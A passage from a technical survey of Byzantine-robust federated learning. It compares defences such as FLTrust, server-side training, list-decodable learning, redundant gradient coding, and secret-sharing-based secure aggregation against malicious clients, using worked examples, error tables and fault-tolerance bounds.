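Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), 10 honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and 90 malicious clients send (−60, 80). The malicious updates have a negative cosine similarity with the server's update, so the server ignores them and returns (0.8, 0.6). If the attackers send (60, −80) instead, their trust score is 0.6, compared with 0.8 for the honest clients. Rescaling shortens their updates to (0.6, −0.8), and the aggregate is about (0.63, −0.62). The aggregate still makes progress in the server's direction, as it does whenever any score is positive. But the attackers control the other coordinate, so with a malicious majority the result depends heavily on the quality of the server's own update.

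Combining the server's data with the clients' data reduces error. On MNIST with different data at each client, training on the server's 100 examples alone gave an error of 21%, while FLTrust reached 5%. Under an attack designed for FLTrust, its error stayed close to that of unattacked averaging with up to about 60% of clients malicious on three of six datasets, but only up to about 40% on the other three. The 40% figure is below the one-half limit that the method is supposed to overcome.

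### When the server's data are unrepresentative

The same paper tested what happens when too many of the server's examples come from one class. The table shows FLTrust's test error. In the columns with an attack, 20% of clients were malicious and used the attack designed for FLTrust.

| Share of server data from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
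|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% (representative) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Guessing among ten classes would give an error of 90%. On CIFAR-10, the model failed even without attackers when 80% of the server's data came from one class. On MNIST, the trimmed mean had an error of 22% under the same attack, so using bad server data can be worse than using none.

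The theory mostly assumes that this problem doesn't arise. The guarantees for Zeno and FLTrust require the server's sample to represent the clients' data as a whole. *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a mistake in Zeno's convergence proof, which treats the loss on the server's sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the new model. But the server chose the updates because they did well on that sample, so the estimate is biased downward.

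Molodtsov and colleagues prove convergence for a related method that also needs only one honest client. Part of the remaining error shrinks as the server's sample grows, and another part reflects differences between clients' data. If one client in 100 is honest, the starting error takes up to 100 times as many rounds to shrink as it would with no attackers. The proof also assumes a limit on how fast honest gradients diverge as the model moves away from the optimum, and this limit excludes the curved and flat clients.

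If the server and the clients do draw data from the same distribution, the best possible accuracy is known up to a constant factor. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the server looks for the few directions in which the updates vary suspiciously. It relies on its own data in those directions and on the clients' average in all others. If the malicious clients are a random selection, the error bound is proportional to 1/√α, where α is the honest share, so cutting that share from 80% to 20% only doubles the bound. The attackers must not know the server's data, or they could tailor their updates to it.

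Imperfect server data can still be useful. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) gave the server 900 synthetic letters in a cursive font for a task on real handwriting. For CIFAR-10, they gave it 900 photographs from another collection, which had no frogs, although frogs are one of the ten classes. In each round, the server discarded the half of the updates with the lowest scores, took the geometric median of the rest, and then trained briefly on its own data.

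With 60% of clients malicious, accuracy reached about 80% on handwriting and 54% on CIFAR-10. Training on the server's data alone gave roughly 22% on each task. Scoring without the extra training gave 2% on handwriting and about 10% on CIFAR-10, so the server needed both. The attackers in these tests only reversed their updates or changed their labels, and none tried to exploit the scoring rule. There is also no proof that the method works in general.

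### Return several models

A server that returns both 0 and 10 in the example with two groups of 50 is certain to include a good answer. List-decodable learning uses this idea. Training produces a short list of models, at least one of which is good, so it aims for less than the one-half limit assumes. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *LiD-FL*, apply it to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models and updates it in each round:

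1. It picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model and sends its update. The server adds the resulting model to the list, which now has q + 1 entries.
3. Every client tests all of these models on its own data and votes for the one with the lowest loss.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

If γ is the honest share of clients, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down. With 40 honest clients out of 100, two models are enough. If all 40 vote for the same candidate out of three, the attackers can get it deleted only by giving each of the other two at least 40 votes, but they have only 60 votes in total. With 20 honest clients, the list needs five models, and with an honest majority, it needs only one.

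A longer list slows training. The best model on the list improves only when the server picks both that model and an honest client, which happens with probability γ/q. With the shortest permitted lists, this happens in 20% of rounds if 40 clients are honest and in 4% if 20 are.

At the end, each client tests the listed models on its own data and uses the one that does best. A hospital with patient records can do this easily, but a new user without data can't. The server can't choose for that user by majority vote either, because the attackers would outvote the honest clients.

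The convergence proof assumes strongly convex losses and clients with similar data, so that honest clients tend to vote for the same model. The server also needs to know a lower bound on the honest share. If an attacker registers 9,900 fake clients alongside 100 honest ones, the list has to hold 100 models.

Liu, Shan and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten characters with 35 clients, 60% of them malicious. The best model on the list was at least 71% accurate under each of six attacks, even though the attackers always voted for the worst model. That minimum fell to 60% when the attackers spread their votes at random over the poorer models. Plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a rule that clips long updates each fell to 1% accuracy or less under its worst attack.

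### Have several clients compute each gradient

Finding the exact optimum requires 2f-redundancy, which real clients' data rarely satisfy. A server that hands out the data itself can create this redundancy by giving each data point to 2f + 1 clients. Any n − 2f clients then hold all the data between them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, use this as follows:

1. The server divides the clients into groups of 2f + 1 and gives all members of a group the same data.
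2. Each client computes the sum of the gradients for its group's data.
3. For each group, the server accepts the sum that a majority of members sent. At most f of them are malicious, so at least f + 1 send the correct sum.
4. The server adds up the accepted sums.

The result is exactly the gradient that training without attackers would produce, however much the groups' data differ. As with replicated servers, honest members of a group must compute identical results. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that no scheme of this kind works with fewer than 2f + 1 copies. With 2f copies, half could be false, which leaves no honest majority.

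Tolerating more malicious clients this way requires more computation. To tolerate 2 malicious clients out of 100, the server forms 20 groups of five, and each client does five times as much work. To tolerate 12, it forms four groups of 25, and each client does 25 times as much work. Tolerating 49 would require 99 clients to compute every gradient.

The server needs fewer copies of each gradient if it checks some of the work itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only f + 1. When two clients report different sums for the same data, the server asks both for the sum over half of the data, then over a quarter, and so on until it reaches a single data point on which they disagree. It computes that gradient itself and excludes whoever lied. For 1,000 data points, this takes about ten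 steps. With f = 10, each gradient needs 11 copies instead of 21, and the server recomputes at most ten gradients per round. The method works even if most of the clients computing the same gradient are malicious, as long as one of them is honest.

Both methods suit a data centre in which one company owns the data and rents the computers. They conflict with the purpose of federated learning, because tolerating two malicious hospitals by majority vote would require storing every patient's record at five hospitals, and any malicious hospital among the five could read it. Copying the records also wouldn't reveal false ones, since all five hospitals would compute the same gradient from them.

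### Attackers who can only change labels

A Byzantine client can send any vector, but some attackers can only tamper with data. Someone who mislabels a hospital's scans, for example, may have no access to the software that computes the updates. In logistic regression, the gradient for one example is (p − y)x, where x is the input, y is the label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. Flipping the label adds x to the gradient or subtracts x from it, so the attacker can't shift it by more than the length of the input.

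This can make the plain average the safer choice. Suppose no false gradient is farther than A from the honest mean, and let σ be the honest standard deviation. Then f malicious clients shift the average by at most fA/n. The trimmed mean's worst-case error is σ√(f/(n − 2f)), so the average has the better guarantee if

A/σ < n/√(f(n − 2f)).

With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the right-hand side is about 2.9. Limiting the attackers to false gradients within 2.9σ hardly helps the trimmed mean, because values only 0.58σ from the honest mean can cause its worst-case error. The condition is easier to meet when honest clients' data differ a lot, because σ is then large.

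Tests in *FLTrust* allow a comparison. In these, 20% of clients trained on flipped labels and all other clients were honest. The table gives the test error:

| Dataset | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, similar clients | 6% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| MNIST, different clients | 6% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 14% | 15% | 26% | 21% |
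| CIFAR-10 | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 12% | 39% | 15% | 13% |
| HAR (phone sensors) | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Plain averaging was best on three datasets and worst on HAR. The condition may partly explain this. Without an attack, the trimmed mean and the median did almost as well as averaging on HAR, which suggests that honest gradients were similar and σ was small. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, both rules lost 4 to 9 percentage points even without an attack. Averaging also did worse than the median in Tertulino and colleagues' hospital test, where a third of the participants reversed their outcomes.

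The assumption is risky because it depends on what attackers can do. If one of them controls the software as well as the labels, plain averaging again tolerates no malicious clients.

### Secret updates and another one-third limit

The robust rules described so far let the server see every update, which can reveal private data. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack that reconstructs training images from gradients almost pixel by pixel. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of all updates to the server. The server can compute only the plain average from that sum, so robust secure aggregation has to compare updates while they remain hidden.

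Shamir secret sharing, a common building block, splits a number into n shares so that any t of them reveal nothing about it and any t + 1 can recover it. For t = 1, a client can hide the number 5 as the height of a straight line at x = 0. It picks a random slope, say 2, and gives four other clients the heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 7, 9, 11 and 13. A line through one known point can reach any height at x = 0, but two points determine the line. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that one share leaves every secret equally likely. For larger t, they use a polynomial of degree t with random coefficients.

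Now suppose the third client is malicious and reports 15 instead of 11. The points for 7, 9 and 13 still lie on one line, and no other line passes through more than two of the four reported points, so the server can recover the 5. With only three shares, 7, 9 and 15, each pair would have given a different secret (5, 3 or −3), and the server couldn't have told which pair came from honest clients.

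The general limit follows from the fact that two different polynomials of degree t agree at no more than t points:

1. The correct polynomial matches all the honest shares, of which there are at least n − t.
2. A wrong polynomial matches at most t honest shares.
3. It may also match all t false shares, which makes at most 2t matches.
4. The server can be sure of the correct polynomial only if n − t > 2t, or n ≥ 3t + 1.

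With 100 clients, the limit is 33. This is the bound for Reed–Solomon codes, because the shares are symbols of such a code.

One third appears here because the same number t limits both how many clients may pool their shares and how many may lie. If these limits are set separately, at c and e, the condition is n ≥ c + 2e + 1. With 100 clients and c = 10, up to 44 may lie. With c = 0, the polynomial is a constant, so every client holds a plain copy of the number, and the condition becomes n ≥ 2e + 1, the same as for a majority vote.

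### Comparing hidden updates

Clients can add two hidden numbers without revealing them, because if each client adds its shares of the two numbers, the results are shares of the sum. But Krum needs squared distances between updates, and squaring raises the degree of the polynomial.

Suppose a second client hides the number 2 with the line 2 + x. Each shareholder subtracts its share of 2 from its share of 5 and squares the difference. The results lie on the curve (3 + x)² = 9 + 6x + x², whose height at x = 0 is 9, the squared distance between 5 and 2. The server can recover this squared distance without reconstructing either number. But the curve is a parabola, so the server needs three correct points instead of the two that determine a line.

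In general, the degree doubles to 2t. A wrong polynomial can now match 2t honest results and t false ones, so the condition becomes n − t > 3t, or n ≥ 4t + 1. With 100 clients, the limit falls to 24, although Krum alone would tolerate 48. Each client that drops out also leaves the server with one fewer share, so if ten of the 100 may drop out, the limit is 22. Once the server has chosen which updates to keep, the clients add their shares of those updates, and the server recovers only the sum.

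The trimmed mean is harder to combine with secret sharing because it has to sort the hidden values, which takes many more steps than adding and multiplying them.

### Verifiable shares

Verifiable secret sharing lets the server recognise false shares. When a client splits its update into shares, it also publishes a cryptographic commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial. The commitments hide the coefficients but let anyone check whether a share matches them. Like signatures in agreement protocols, they let others prove that a participant lied, so they don't have to outvote it.

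The server can then discard false shares and needs only t + 1 correct ones, so the condition for recovering a number is n ≥ 2t + 1. For squared distances, clients must also prove that they did the calculation correctly. If they do, 2t + 1 correct results are enough, and the condition is n ≥ 3t + 1. The table gives the largest t for 100 clients:

| What the server recovers | It has to correct false shares | It can recognise false shares |
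|---|---:|---:|
| A hidden number or a sum | 33 | 49 |
| A squared distance | 24 | 33 |

Commitments also stop a malicious client from handing out shares that don't belong to any single polynomial, which is a form of equivocation. They don't show that the hidden update is honest, since a client can follow the protocol and still share −509. The system still needs a robust aggregation rule, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

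### Several servers

Clients can also send their shares to several servers instead of to one another. The conditions on sharing then apply to the servers, so the number of malicious clients the system can tolerate depends only on how the servers combine the updates. MUDGUARD can tolerate most of the clients being malicious, as long as fewer than half of the servers are. Earlier systems that hide updates, such as FLAME and EIFFeL, need a majority of honest clients.

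The servers group similar updates without seeing them, compute a separate aggregate for each group, and send each client only its own group's aggregate. The servers do not have to decide which group is honest, but clients may end up with different models, as in list-decodable learning. An attacker who behaves well enough to join the honest group receives that group's model, and the grouping can also put an honest client among the attackers.

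In tests on images, average accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points below that of plain averaging without attackers. Secrecy greatly increased the time and communication needed for each round. For one large CIFAR-10 model, a round took 48 seconds and used 5.9 gigabytes of communication, compared with 24 seconds and 0.8 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning.

If clients trust the server and only want to hide their data from one another and from the public, the server can see the updates and add random noise to what it publishes. This approach, called differential privacy, avoids the limits of secret sharing but reduces accuracy. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* proves a lower bound on the error for any f below n/2. The privacy term in this bound is proportional to d(1 + f/n)/(n − f)², where d is the number of parameters. Going from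 no malicious clients to 49 out of 100 multiplies that term by about 5.7, because each client's data is hidden among the data of fewer honest clients.
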